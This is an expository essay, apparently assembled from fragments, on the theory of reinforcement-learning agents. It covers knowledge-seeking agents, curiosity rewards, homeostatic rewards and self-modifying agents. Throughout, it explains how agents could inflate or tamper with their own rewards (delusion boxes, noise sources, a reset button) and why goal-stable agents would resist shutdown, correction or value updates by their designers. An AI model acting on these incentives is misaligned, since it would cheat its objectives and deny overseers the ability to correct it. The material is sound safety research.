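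These experiments did not include a delusion box, so they test exploration and resistance to noise. An interesting further test would be to add the blue tile from the wireheading demonstration, which sets all later rewards to the maximum. In these mazes, only the reward distinguishes a dispenser from an empty tile. A KL agent that stepped on the blue tile would therefore lose its only evidence about where the dispenser was, so it should avoid the tile while it is still uncertain of the dispenser's location.

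### What the optimality theorems cover

The main theoretical result about these agents is that they are strongly asymptotically optimal if the true world is among their hypotheses. This means that, with probability 1, the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best achievable value shrinks to zero over time, where value is measured by the agent's own utility function.

*AIXIjs* reports asymptotic optimality for the Square and Shannon agents in deterministic environments only. The sources differ on the KL agent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state strong asymptotic optimality for deterministic computable environments, while *AIXIjs* credits Orseau with a proof of asymptotic optimality in general environments, including noisy ones.

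AIXI learns the value of the policy it is following, but may never learn what its other options would have led to. *AIXIjs* cites a theorem that in some environments the value of such an agent's policy eventually stays exactly one half below the optimum, on a scale from 0 to 1. Orseau and colleagues show that the KL agent, by contrast, learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, including in noisy worlds.

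An agent can learn to predict without becoming certain which hypothesis is true. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Until then, no observation can distinguish it from the hypothesis that they will stay green, and there are always similar hypotheses with later dates.

The entropy-seeking formula also needs a correction before it works with a prior like AIXI's. Some programs in that prior stop without returning a percept, so the probabilities of the possible percepts can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely worlds. One action has a 0.1 probability of returning a 0 in the first world and a 0.1 probability of returning a 1 in the second. The other action has a 0.5 probability of returning a 0 in both worlds. Under the uncorrected formula, the first action is worth 0.43 bits and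 the second 0.5, so the agent prefers the action that cannot distinguish the worlds. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 raises the first action's value to 1 bit and lowers the second's to 0.

No computer can run these agents exactly. For finite lifetimes, Leike and Hutter prove that policies within any chosen margin of the optimum are limit-computable, as AIXI is. Their bound for exactly optimal policies is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, and they doubt that anyone can improve it.

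Traps complicate all of these guarantees. If an agent falls into a state where it observes the same thing whatever it does, no policy can do better from there, so the agent counts as optimal from then on. Orseau and colleagues prove that the KL agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since it could learn nothing more inside one. But an agent can avoid only the traps it has some reason to expect, and it finds out about the others by exploring.

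Orseau contrasted this with a simpler definition of knowledge, the ability to predict all one's future observations. An agent with that goal might jump into a trap on purpose, because its predictions would then be perfect.

### Whether such an agent suits general intelligence

Ring and Orseau think the knowledge-seeker may be the best choice for an artificial general intelligence because it is the only one of their four designs that resists the delusion box. The comparison is fair, but it covers only whether an agent pursues the goal its designer specified. It doesn't address whether the designer would want the results.

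None of the three utility functions refers to people, or to any outcome other than what the agent observes and learns. In one run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, a KL agent came across the reward dispenser early on, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited. The agent is meant to behave this way, but this also means that a designer could not steer it with rewards, because a reward is just another observation, and a predictable reward contains no information. A knowledge-seeking cleaning robot would clean a floor only if it expected to learn something from it, and it might learn more by tipping out the dustbin and watching where the dust settled.

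A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to avoid a destructive experiment, even one that would destroy a person or a city, unless it would learn more by leaving its subject intact. Suppose the agent could dig up an ants' nest and learn 5 bits at once, or watch the nest and learn 0.1 bits a day. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, watching is worth $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$ bits, so the agent leaves the nest alone. With a factor of 0.95, watching is worth only 2 bits, so the agent digs.

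An agent with a long horizon might preserve people and cities because they are complicated enough to be sources of information, as it does the nest at 0.99, but only while there is enough left to learn. Even then, it could interfere with them if that were more informative than watching. The theorem about traps does not protect people either, because a trap in that sense is a place where the agent itself stops learning. An accident that kills everyone nearby but leaves the agent's sensors working is therefore not a trap.

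The agent also has a reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau note that if the environment can rewrite its program, a knowledge-seeker has to prevent this to keep choosing its actions intelligently. They argue that it would still do more than survive. Their example is a simplified agent that scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. This agent must stay intact to score, but staying intact does not guarantee surprising observations, so it must keep looking for them. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make a knowledge-seeker only "somewhat more timorous". Switching the agent off or correcting its program would also end the kind of learning it now values, so it has a reason to resist its designers, although it has no interest in faking its observations.

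A designer who wants useful work from the agent could add reward back. BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that Leike and Hutter describe, acts as a KL agent when it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and seeks reward otherwise. The threshold falls toward zero over time. If the discounting meets certain conditions, the average gap between BayesExp's expected reward and the optimum shrinks to zero, which AIXI can't guarantee. However, the reward-seeking part has the same incentive to use a delusion box as any other reward-seeker. AIXI might never explore enough to find the box, but BayesExp explores more thoroughly and is more likely to find it.

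## Curiosity, satiation and other internal rewards

No computer can run the knowledge-seeking agents exactly, so practical systems use substitutes that need less computation. An intrinsic reward is a number that the agent's own software calculates from its experience, for example to reward it for seeing something new. Designers usually add this number to the task reward, because an agent that explores at random may never find a rare task reward and would then have nothing to learn from. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play.

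An intrinsic reward also gives the agent something new to exploit. The software calculates it from observations, which depend on the agent's actions, and from stored records, which the agent might be able to change.

### Five internal rewards and how to inflate them

Prediction-error curiosity pays the agent for being wrong. A world model $f$ predicts what the agent will observe after the action $a_t$, and the reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome:

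$$r_t=\lVert f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

$x_t$ is the current picture, and $\phi$ is a network that condenses a picture into a shorter list of numbers. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments. With one version of $\phi$, the agents collected more game points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, although they were not trained on points. This is probably because game designers lead players towards new things, so agents that seek new things often earn points too.

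To inflate this reward, an agent has to make its observations unpredictable. A cleaning robot could kick up dust in front of its camera, or program a delusion box to output random numbers. No model can learn to predict those, so the reward would never fade.

A visit-count bonus gives more reward for states the agent has seldom seen. A common form is $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the state $s$, including the present one. A hundred visits to the same state earn a total of 18.6, while single visits to a hundred different states earn 100. If images rarely repeat exactly, designers can use pseudo-counts, which a statistical model derives from how familiar an image is. A robot could keep either kind of bonus high, without any source of randomness, by rearranging the furniture into a new pattern every day.

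Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the question of what happens next with an artificial one. A target network with fixed random weights turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the target's output. The reward is the second network's error:

$$r_t=\lVert \hat f(x_{t+1})-f_{\text{target}}(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

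The error is small for pictures like those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. The target always gives the same output for the same picture, so there is a correct answer to learn. An agent could still inflate the reward if it kept showing itself unfamiliar pictures.

Learning progress pays for improvement. If $e(\theta)$ is the error of a world model with parameters $\theta$ on the latest observation, the reward is the drop in that error after one training step:

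$$r_t=e(\theta_t)-e(\theta_{t+1})$$

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace both this learning-progress reward and prediction-error curiosity to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. Pure noise should eventually yield no reward on average, because training does not help to predict it. To keep receiving reward, an agent that controls its own input would need a supply of learnable patterns it has not yet learned. A delusion box could provide them by showing a new simple pattern whenever the model has mastered the last one.

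An agent could also gain reward from forgetting. Suppose that training on picture A lowers the model's error on A from 5 to 2 but raises its error on picture B back to 5, and that training on B does the reverse. An agent that alternates between the two pictures then receives a reward of 3, the drop in error, at every step indefinitely, while its model never gets better at both.

Empowerment pays for influence instead of novelty. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use the following definition, in which the agent fixes $n$ actions in advance and looks only at the last observation:

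$$\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(a_1,\dots,a_n\,;\,o_n)$$

The mutual information $I$ is the average number of bits that the observation provides about which actions came before it. An agent has 2 bits of empowerment if four actions reliably lead to four different pictures, and none if every action leads to the same random static. Noise therefore can't inflate empowerment, but a display that responds to the agent's actions can. A delusion box that printed the robot's last ten yes-or-no choices on the picture would give it 10 bits, even if the robot could not move anything in the house.

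The other four rewards also depend on stored records. An agent with access to those records could erase its visit counts, scramble the network that makes its predictions, or replace its trained world model with an untrained copy and earn the reward for learning progress again. These would be reward tampering, whereas rearranging the furniture is only reward hacking.

### The television with a remote control

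In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested a common thought experiment about curious agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found it. Agents that also received a curiosity reward based on prediction error typically learned to reach it every time.

The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel, so the agent could produce unpredictable images at any time. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training some agents still reached the goal consistently.

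The television disrupted both versions of $\phi$ used in the experiment, including one called inverse dynamics, which trains $\phi$ by having it help guess which action led from one picture to the next. This version tends to keep only features that the agent can affect, so it should ignore a television that changes by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails when the agent has a remote control, because the picture then depends on the agent's action but is still unpredictable.

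Watching this television, like staring at a detuned one, is reward hacking and not wireheading. But the agent would have the same reason to use a delusion box that produced noise.

Random network distillation was meant to solve the problem. The information-seeking agent ignores noise by design, but methods based on information gain are hard to scale up, so Burda and colleagues wanted a method that needed only one extra pass through a network. Their agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The target network always gives the same output for a given picture, but the pictures themselves can still be random, and a screen full of static practically never shows the same one twice.

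Bhaskara and Wang tested this weakness in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Every cell shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid each cell always shows the same pattern, and in the other half every visit produces a new random one. The agents explored for 35,000 steps, and the experimenters then measured how well the resulting world model predicted the half that it could learn. The table gives the mean error over five runs:

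| Exploration reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 |

Random network distillation fails almost as badly as plain prediction error if its input contains the noise. It does well if its input is the agent's position, but then the designer has removed the noise by hand, which would be difficult in a real house with a television. Learning progress is less affected by the noise but does worse than random movement, because a single observation gives only a rough estimate of how much the model can still improve. Random movement also works unusually well in this grid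 because there are no walls to get stuck behind.

Bhaskara and Wang's method, Curiosity-Critic, trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain after training, and subtracts this estimate from the current error to get the reward. The reward on a random cell then falls to about zero. The estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the world model was accurate.

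The random half of this grid has a fixed noise level, which the second network can learn. An agent that could keep inventing new sources of noise would still collect a reward from each one until the network learned its noise level. Curiosity-Critic would also keep rewarding the agent that alternates between pictures A and B, because the network's estimate would settle at 2 while each visit began with an error of 5. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) treats noise that the agent causes as part of the problem, and proposes representations computed after the event to separate noise from novelty. Another approach trains several world models and rewards the agent where they disagree. It tolerates noise better, but the designer has to train and run all the models.

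### When the best policy learns less

The television experiments show how trained agents behaved, whereas Viteri and colleagues work out which policies are optimal under each reward. They find that several rewards favor the less informative choice.

Their example is a machine whose alarm either goes off once, after an unknown delay, or never goes off. The agent's first action commits it permanently to either inspection or play. If it inspects, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display goes dark. If it plays, the display stays on, and the agent can press either of two buttons, each of which shows its own digit in a random color. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes and knows from the start how the display works.

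An agent that inspects gives up nothing of value, because it knows the rule and could simulate everything the display would have shown, flipping its own coins for the colors. If it plays instead, it cannot make up for the answer it skipped, because the alarm might still ring later, however long the agent has waited.

Yet most of the rewards favor play:

- A visit-count bonus favors play over any period of at least 64 steps, because a dark display shows the same thing again and again.
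- The two entropy-seeking utilities, Square and Shannon, favor play at every discount factor below 1, because the colors are unpredictable.
- Empowerment favors play because the buttons control the digit, which is worth 1 bit each time the display is on.
- Information gain favors inspection over any finite period and at every discount factor below 1.

Rewarding information gain does not always give an agent a reason to inspect its environment. For example, an agent may assign a probability of 1/2 to an alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to the second, and so on, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. Inspection provides 1 bit immediately and waiting provides the other on average, but an agent that only waits also gains 2 bits in the end. If the agent sums information over an infinite future without discounting, every policy earns the same total, so inspection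 adds no reward.

What a curious agent prefers to learn also depends on how its reward measures changes in belief. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, described by four unknown bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the reward is information gain, the first action gives 4 bits and the second gives 3. Now suppose the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities. Each bit learned separately takes a probability of 1/2 from the worlds it rules out and adds it to the remaining worlds, which is a total change of 1. The second action therefore gives 3, while the first gives only $15/16+15/16=1.875$, so the agent prefers the second action even though it learns less.

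Viteri and colleagues also prove that a policy that explores strictly better always has higher total undiscounted information gain, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. The theorem does not cover the alarm example, because the alarm could ring at infinitely many different times. Even an agent that optimized the other rewards perfectly would choose to play, so the problem does not come from poor training.

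### A reward with a ceiling

Curiosity rewards have no natural limit, since a source of noise or new pictures can go on paying. Rewards modeled on bodily needs work differently. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state by variables such as its temperature and blood sugar. Each variable $h_i$ has an ideal value $h_i^*$, its setpoint. The drive measures how far the animal is from these values:

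$$D(H)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^n}$$

The parameters $m$ and $n$ determine how steeply the drive rises with the size of a need. The reward for an action is the drop in drive that it causes:

$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

With a single need and $m=n=1$, an animal that is 6 units short of food has a drive of 6. A meal of 4 units lowers the drive to 2, giving a reward of 4. A second such meal takes the animal 2 units past its setpoint, so the drive stays at 2 and the reward is 0. A third raises the drive to 6, giving a reward of −4. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that food rewards a hungry animal but punishes one already at or beyond its setpoint.

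The total reward has a ceiling because neighboring terms cancel. Writing $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, the sum over $T$ steps without discounting is

$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T$$

This is a telescoping sum. The drive is never negative, so the total reward is at most $D_0$, the initial drive. An agent gains nothing by letting a need grow and then relieving it, because the growth subtracts exactly as much reward as the relief adds.

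Discounting does not raise the ceiling. For three steps, collecting the terms for each drive gives

$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\gamma^2(D_2-D_3)=D_0-(1-\gamma)D_1-\gamma(1-\gamma)D_2-\gamma^2D_3$$

Every term after $D_0$ reduces the total, and longer sums have the same form. Keramati and Gutkin use this identity to prove that, for paths that end at the setpoint, maximizing discounted reward also minimizes discounted deviation from it. Without discounting, a path that strays far from the setpoint before reaching it would yield as much reward as a direct one.

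The ceiling on total reward disappears if the agent can get reward without relieving a need. To model binge eating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus $T_{\text{taste}}$ for each bite of very tasty food. After $k$ bites, the undiscounted total is $D_0-D_k+kT_{\text{taste}}$, which can grow with the number of bites. Their simulated animal ate past its setpoint and stayed above it.

A bounded reward of this kind looks safer than an unbounded one, because an agent can't earn more than the starting drive by cheating. Chase Metoyer tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026).

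### An agent with a reset button for its needs

Metoyer's agents had three needs: to explore, to grasp something and to open a door. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at $3\times0.5^2=0.75$. Seeing a new view relieved the first need slightly, while picking up the key and opening the door relieved the other two. The agents' reward was the drop in drive plus the task reward, which was close to 1 for a quick solution and 0 for a failure.

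One of the agents' seven possible actions, "done", normally has no effect in these puzzles, but in half of the comparison it set all three needs to zero without penalty. This is reward tampering because the action changes an input to the reward function.

Metoyer distinguishes tampering from "farming", in which the agent repeats a rewarded event in the world, for example by dropping a key and picking it up again. Farming is reward hacking, but it does not alter the reward mechanism.

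Each agent trained for two million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some settings used advantage normalization, which rescales the learning signals in each batch to a common size. The faster needs grew by 1/40 per step and the slower ones by 1/160. The table shows how many of the 20 agents in each setting learned to solve the puzzle.

| Puzzle and setting | Reset available | No reset |
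|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow needs, normalization on | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey, slow needs, normalization off | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey, fast needs, normalization on | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey, fast needs, normalization off | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor, slow needs, normalization on | 0 | 20 |

Across the DoorKey rows, 71 of 80 agents succeeded without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, all 20 agents succeeded without the reset and none did with it. On DoorKey with normalization, 11 of 20 agents succeeded with the task reward alone. Adding the satiation reward raised this to 20 when needs grew slowly. Adding the reset button as well, which let agents fill the internal reward themselves, cut it to 1, fewer than with no internal reward.

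### Why the optimum still solves the puzzle

An agent that never solves the puzzle earns no task reward, so its total return cannot exceed 0.75, however often it presses the button. Solving the puzzle earns more, since a typical DoorKey layout can be solved in 17 of the 640 allowed steps, for a task reward of $1-0.9\times17/640=0.976$. An agent that presses the button once at the start and then takes this route gets a total of about 1.7, before discounting.

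Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each puzzle. In every layout, the best route found with the reset earned at least 1.46 after discounting and included one or two button presses on the way to solving the puzzle. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on the same layouts, they earned a median of 0.69 to 0.72. They collected nearly all of the satiation reward but missed the larger reward for solving the puzzle.

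The agents with the reset button did poorly on their own objective. An agent that watches the noisy television forever, by contrast, may be following the best policy for its reward, because prediction-error rewards have no upper limit.

The check is limited because Metoyer ran it after the experiments and because it assumes that the agent can see the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 window of squares. But agents with the same narrow view learned the puzzles when they had no reset, so the view alone cannot explain the failure.

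A small charge for pressing the button changed the result. These are the DoorKey agents with slow needs and normalization:

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the puzzle | Median share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

On a smaller grid, where Metoyer could calculate the optimum, a button with no penalty for pressing improves the best policy's return by only 0.012, because picking up the key and opening the door relieve the needs anyway. The optimal policy there stops pressing when the penalty exceeds about 0.011. The trained agents changed their behavior somewhere between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, but the experiment included no values in between. At 0.1 they also learned more slowly than agents without the button, although all of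 them eventually succeeded.

### Whether the agents learned to wirehead

The trained DoorKey agents with the reset acted almost at random, so their presses don't show that they learned to wirehead. All 80 pressed the reset more than five times per episode, but an agent that chose among the seven actions at random would press it about 91 times in a full episode. Entropy, which measures how spread out the agents' choices were, had medians between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven actions. The medians for the matching agents without a reset were between 0.07 and 1.14.

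The agents' pressing rates do not show a simple attraction to the button either. An agent choosing at random would press it on 14.3% of steps. Agents with fast needs pressed it more often than that, on 27.0% of steps with normalization and 18.9% without, while those with slow needs pressed it on only 6.1% with normalization and 9.6% without. Metoyer therefore prefers the weaker description that PPO fails to learn the task, its policy stays diffuse, and the pressing rate varies with how fast the needs grow.

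Metoyer offers an explanation that the study did not test. The satiation reward is easy to collect, because a nearly random agent presses the button often enough to keep its needs low. The trained agents received 93% to 96% of the maximum reward this way, so pressing at better moments could add at most about 0.05. Solving the puzzle could add far more, but a nearly random agent seldom reaches the goal. The small, frequent rewards from the button may therefore dominate each batch of training data, and normalization would shrink the rare signal from the goal along with everything else.

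The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, half of them within the first 27,344 steps. Late in training, they picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Most reached the goal by chance but never learned from it. However, agents with the reset and agents trained on the task reward alone also failed without normalization, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect. The study also used only one main configuration of PPO. Changing how strongly the algorithm favors random behavior might matter a great deal, since these agents stayed so close to random.

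### Farming, and the predictions that failed

Without a reset button, some agents farmed the key. In DoorKey with normalization, none did when needs grew slowly, but 9 of 20 did when needs grew by 1/40 per step, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Farming did not help either. It kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum, and the farmers Metoyer examined, at a growth rate of 1/20, had a negative satiation return, between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. By contrast, when Metoyer replaced the satiation reward with a fixed bonus for every event, with no ceiling, all 20 agents farmed it and received about 77 per episode.

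Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of the main experiments and later grouped them into 23 hypotheses. The results supported 14 of them. The other nine failed:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| One formula, combining need growth, discounting and reward size, predicts how many agents farm | Only changes in need growth had the predicted effect |
| Agents do not farm if each event pays only once | The labeling rule counted all 10 as farmers, but replays showed that they were prolonging episodes without repeating events |
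| Farming takes hold before agents find the goal, so starting them near the goal prevents it | 10 of 20 farmed with such starts, and 9 of 20 without |
| Larger satiation rewards cause more farming, and normalization removes this effect | Without normalization, no agent farmed at any reward size |
| Needs that grow back make agents learn faster | Agents whose needs did not grow back learned slightly sooner |
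| Normalization makes more agents press the reset repeatedly | Every agent did so in every setting |
| At a cost of 0.1 per press, agents keep tampering and about 3 of 20 solve the puzzle | All 20 solved it |
| Farming also appears in KeyCorridor, in about 12 of 20 agents at the fastest growth rate | No agent was still farming at the end of training |
| At least 20% of the agents that found the goal and then lost it had partly learned to reach it | 7 of 77 had |

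The mislabeled agents show that counting repeated actions can be misleading. An agent that never learns the puzzle stays in it for hundreds of steps and will pick up the key many times by accident, so a simple threshold mislabels it as a farmer. Metoyer changed the explanation of the main result because of the last failure in the table. Metoyer had first thought that tampering drew agents away from a task they had begun to learn, but most had never begun to learn it.

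## Agents that can change their own goals or policy

A delusion box changes only what an agent observes, and Metoyer's reset button changed only the needs from which the agents' reward was calculated. An agent with access to its own program could also change what it counts as success, for example by adopting a goal that every state of the world satisfies.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a capable agent would normally leave its goal alone, because it judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. He expected almost all self-improving systems to protect their utility functions from modification. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it now values, so it has a strong reason to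 prevent the change.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions:

- The utility function refers to itself. If an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function is zero, the agent gains by editing the stored function.
- The utility function takes up a lot of memory. The agent might delete parts that it never expects to use.
- Other agents can inspect the utility function. An agent that visibly adds a desire for revenge may deter attackers, even if taking revenge would be costly.

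Omohundro doubted that designers could simply forbid self-modification. An agent without access to its own code might build a second agent to run the modified program, or add a layer of software on top of its code and change that instead. Everitt and colleagues take a similar view and ask which agents would have no reason to make harmful changes even if they could make any change.

### Two models of self-modification

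In both of Everitt and colleagues' models, every action has two parts. One is an ordinary action on the world, $\check a_t$, such as a chess move. The other determines what the agent will be like at the next step:

- In policy modification, the action is $a_t=(\check a_t,\pi_{t+1})$, and the agent chooses its next policy.
- In utility modification, the action is $a_t=(\check a_t,u_{t+1})$, and the agent chooses its next utility function. This also changes its policy, because the agent will then do whatever is best under the new function.

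An agent leaves itself unchanged by choosing the policy or utility function it already has. In the policy model, the agent chooses a policy by its name, which could be the text of a computer program. Some policies cannot have names, because a policy's actions include choices among policies, and if every policy could be chosen, there would have to be more policies than there are.

In the models, the agent can make any modification at any time, which exaggerates what a real agent could do. The models also assume that utility and percepts do not depend on the modifications themselves, so the agent is not punished for editing itself, and an edit affects the world only through the agent's later actions.

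Omohundro's exceptions all break this assumption, so they do not contradict the theorems. In the self-referential case, utility depends directly on the stored function. Deleting part of a large function frees memory, which is an effect on the world, and a visible desire for revenge changes how other agents behave.

### Three ways to value a modification

An agent that is considering a modification has to predict how it will act afterwards and decide which utility function should judge the results. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that do this differently:

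$$Q^{\text{he}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ig}}_t(ha)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h')+\gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}_t(h')\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{re}}_t(ha)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h')+\gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}_t(h')\right]$$

$Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, and $V$ is the value of continuing from $h'$, the history after the next percept. The present policy is $\pi$, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy the agent will have after the modification. The subscript $t$ on $Q$ and $V$ means that both are calculated with the present utility function $u_t$, including for all later steps.

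| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy the agent expects to follow | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present one | Adopts a trivial goal and may then care only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will really have | Resists changes to its goal |

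The chess-playing agent described earlier can reset its utility function to a constant 1 through a bug in the text interface. In this example, it earns 0.6 per step by playing well, and its discount factor is 0.9. After the switch it has no reason to play well, and its moves earn only 0.1 per step by the original utility function. The agent switches while making an ordinary chess move, so it still plays well on that step.

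| Agent | Value of switching | Value of not switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $1/(1-0.9)=10$ | $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$ | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | $0.6+0.9\times0.1/(1-0.9)=1.5$ | 6 | Does not switch |

The hedonistic agent counts the utility its future self will assign, which is 1 at every step. The ignorant agent uses its current goal but expects to keep playing well after the switch, so it rates switching and not switching equally. The realistic agent expects to play badly after the switch and counts that as a loss. Any agent that switches gets 1.5 by the original goal, whatever it expected.

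### Why the theorems hold

Theorem 14 states that switching to the constant utility function at every step is optimal for a hedonistic agent. Utility cannot exceed 1 per step, so no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and switching achieves that value. The agent can take any world action when it switches, because the new function gives every history the same score. A hedonistic agent that correctly predicted its future policy would still switch, because the new utility function would give the maximum score to whatever that policy did.

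Theorem 15 covers the ignorant agent, which predicts its future actions from its present policy even if it would modify itself. If two policies differ only in one self-modification, the agent predicts the same percepts for both and assigns them the same value. It might therefore install any program. Everitt and colleagues also count it as self-modification when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. An agent that leaves such damage out of its predictions has no reason to steer around the rock.

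Theorem 16 states that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some percept.
2. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so this flaw lowers the expected value of installing the successor.
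3. The agent could take the same world action and install its original policy instead, which has a higher expected value.
4. An optimal agent therefore rejects the flawed successor. The successor it does install acts optimally after every percept, so the argument applies again at the next step.

The agent may still rewrite itself, for example by installing a faster program that makes the same moves or by swapping indefinitely between equally good programs. The theorem also covers only situations that the agent can reach, so a successor might contain terrible instructions for a position that its own earlier moves rule out.

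The second step matters because an agent that gave some percept a probability of zero would lose nothing in expectation by installing a successor that would act terribly after that percept. The guarantee would then hold with probability 1 under the agent's own beliefs, but it could fail if that percept occurred.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because they define the realistic value function as the expected utility under the original goal, with correct predictions of the agent's behavior. The theorem also shows that such an agent performs well whichever of several equally valued options it chooses. But the theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each modification does. Everitt and colleagues name learning about these effects as an important next step.

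### What goal stability does not protect

A realistic agent keeps its utility function, but the inputs to that function may be corrupted. If the chess agent's utility is the reward it observes, it may gain from reprogramming the chess server to give the maximum reward, just as the cleaning robot gained from its break-in. The agent's goal is still reward after this change, so Theorem 16 does not rule it out, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

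Omohundro's own chess robot has the same weakness. It has a register that counts its wins, and if its goal is to maximize that number, it can increase the number without playing. Omohundro, like Dai, proposes defining utility by what happens in the world, such as games actually won. Protecting a goal therefore helps against wireheading only if the goal already refers to such outcomes.

Stability also has a price when the designers want the agent to change:

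- Correction. Suppose the designers notice a mistake and want to give the chess agent a new goal, under which it would earn 0.1 per step by the old standard. Accepting the change is worth 1.5 to the agent and preventing it is worth 6, so the agent would give up as much as 4.5 to prevent it.
- Value learning. Some designs replace the agent's utility function as the agent learns what people want. A realistic agent would judge each replacement by the function it has now, so it would rather turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.
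- Exploration. Suppose the chess agent makes a random move 10% of the time, which earns 0.1 instead of 0.6. Exploring forever is worth 5.5, and removing the random moves after the present step is worth $0.55+0.9\times6=5.95$. The agent removes them, although it may have needed them to discover a better way of playing.

The theorem covers only changes the agent makes. The same comparison of values implies that the agent would resist its designers, but the formal model doesn't include designers who might intervene. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent also has a formally derived incentive to modify the human process that enforces its goal, if that process obstructs it. This conclusion requires a model that includes the people as well as the agent, and the paper relies on later work on reward tampering for that.

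*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for goals that give an agent no incentive to resist having them updated. The agent must also have no reason to bring about a change of goal itself. To test for this, the agent's best actions are first calculated with the true values, then recalculated on the assumption that a changed goal can never be worth more to the agent than keeping the present one. If the best actions differ, the agent has an incentive to tamper with its goal. An agent that could deter attackers by adopting a desire for revenge would fail this test.

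An agent that accepts updates might still build other agents that do not. *Corrigibility Transformation* therefore calls a goal recursively corrigible only if any agents that the goal gives an agent reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

### Requiring an improvement, or a proof

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a weaker result about goal preservation in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In Proposition 4, a policy chooses both an action and the policy for the next step, and it changes policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard also assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program and that the discount factor is constant. Under these conditions, the agent never modifies itself. A strictly better policy would have to do better after some possible observation, which is impossible because the original policy already makes the best available choice after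 every observation, including the choice of a successor.

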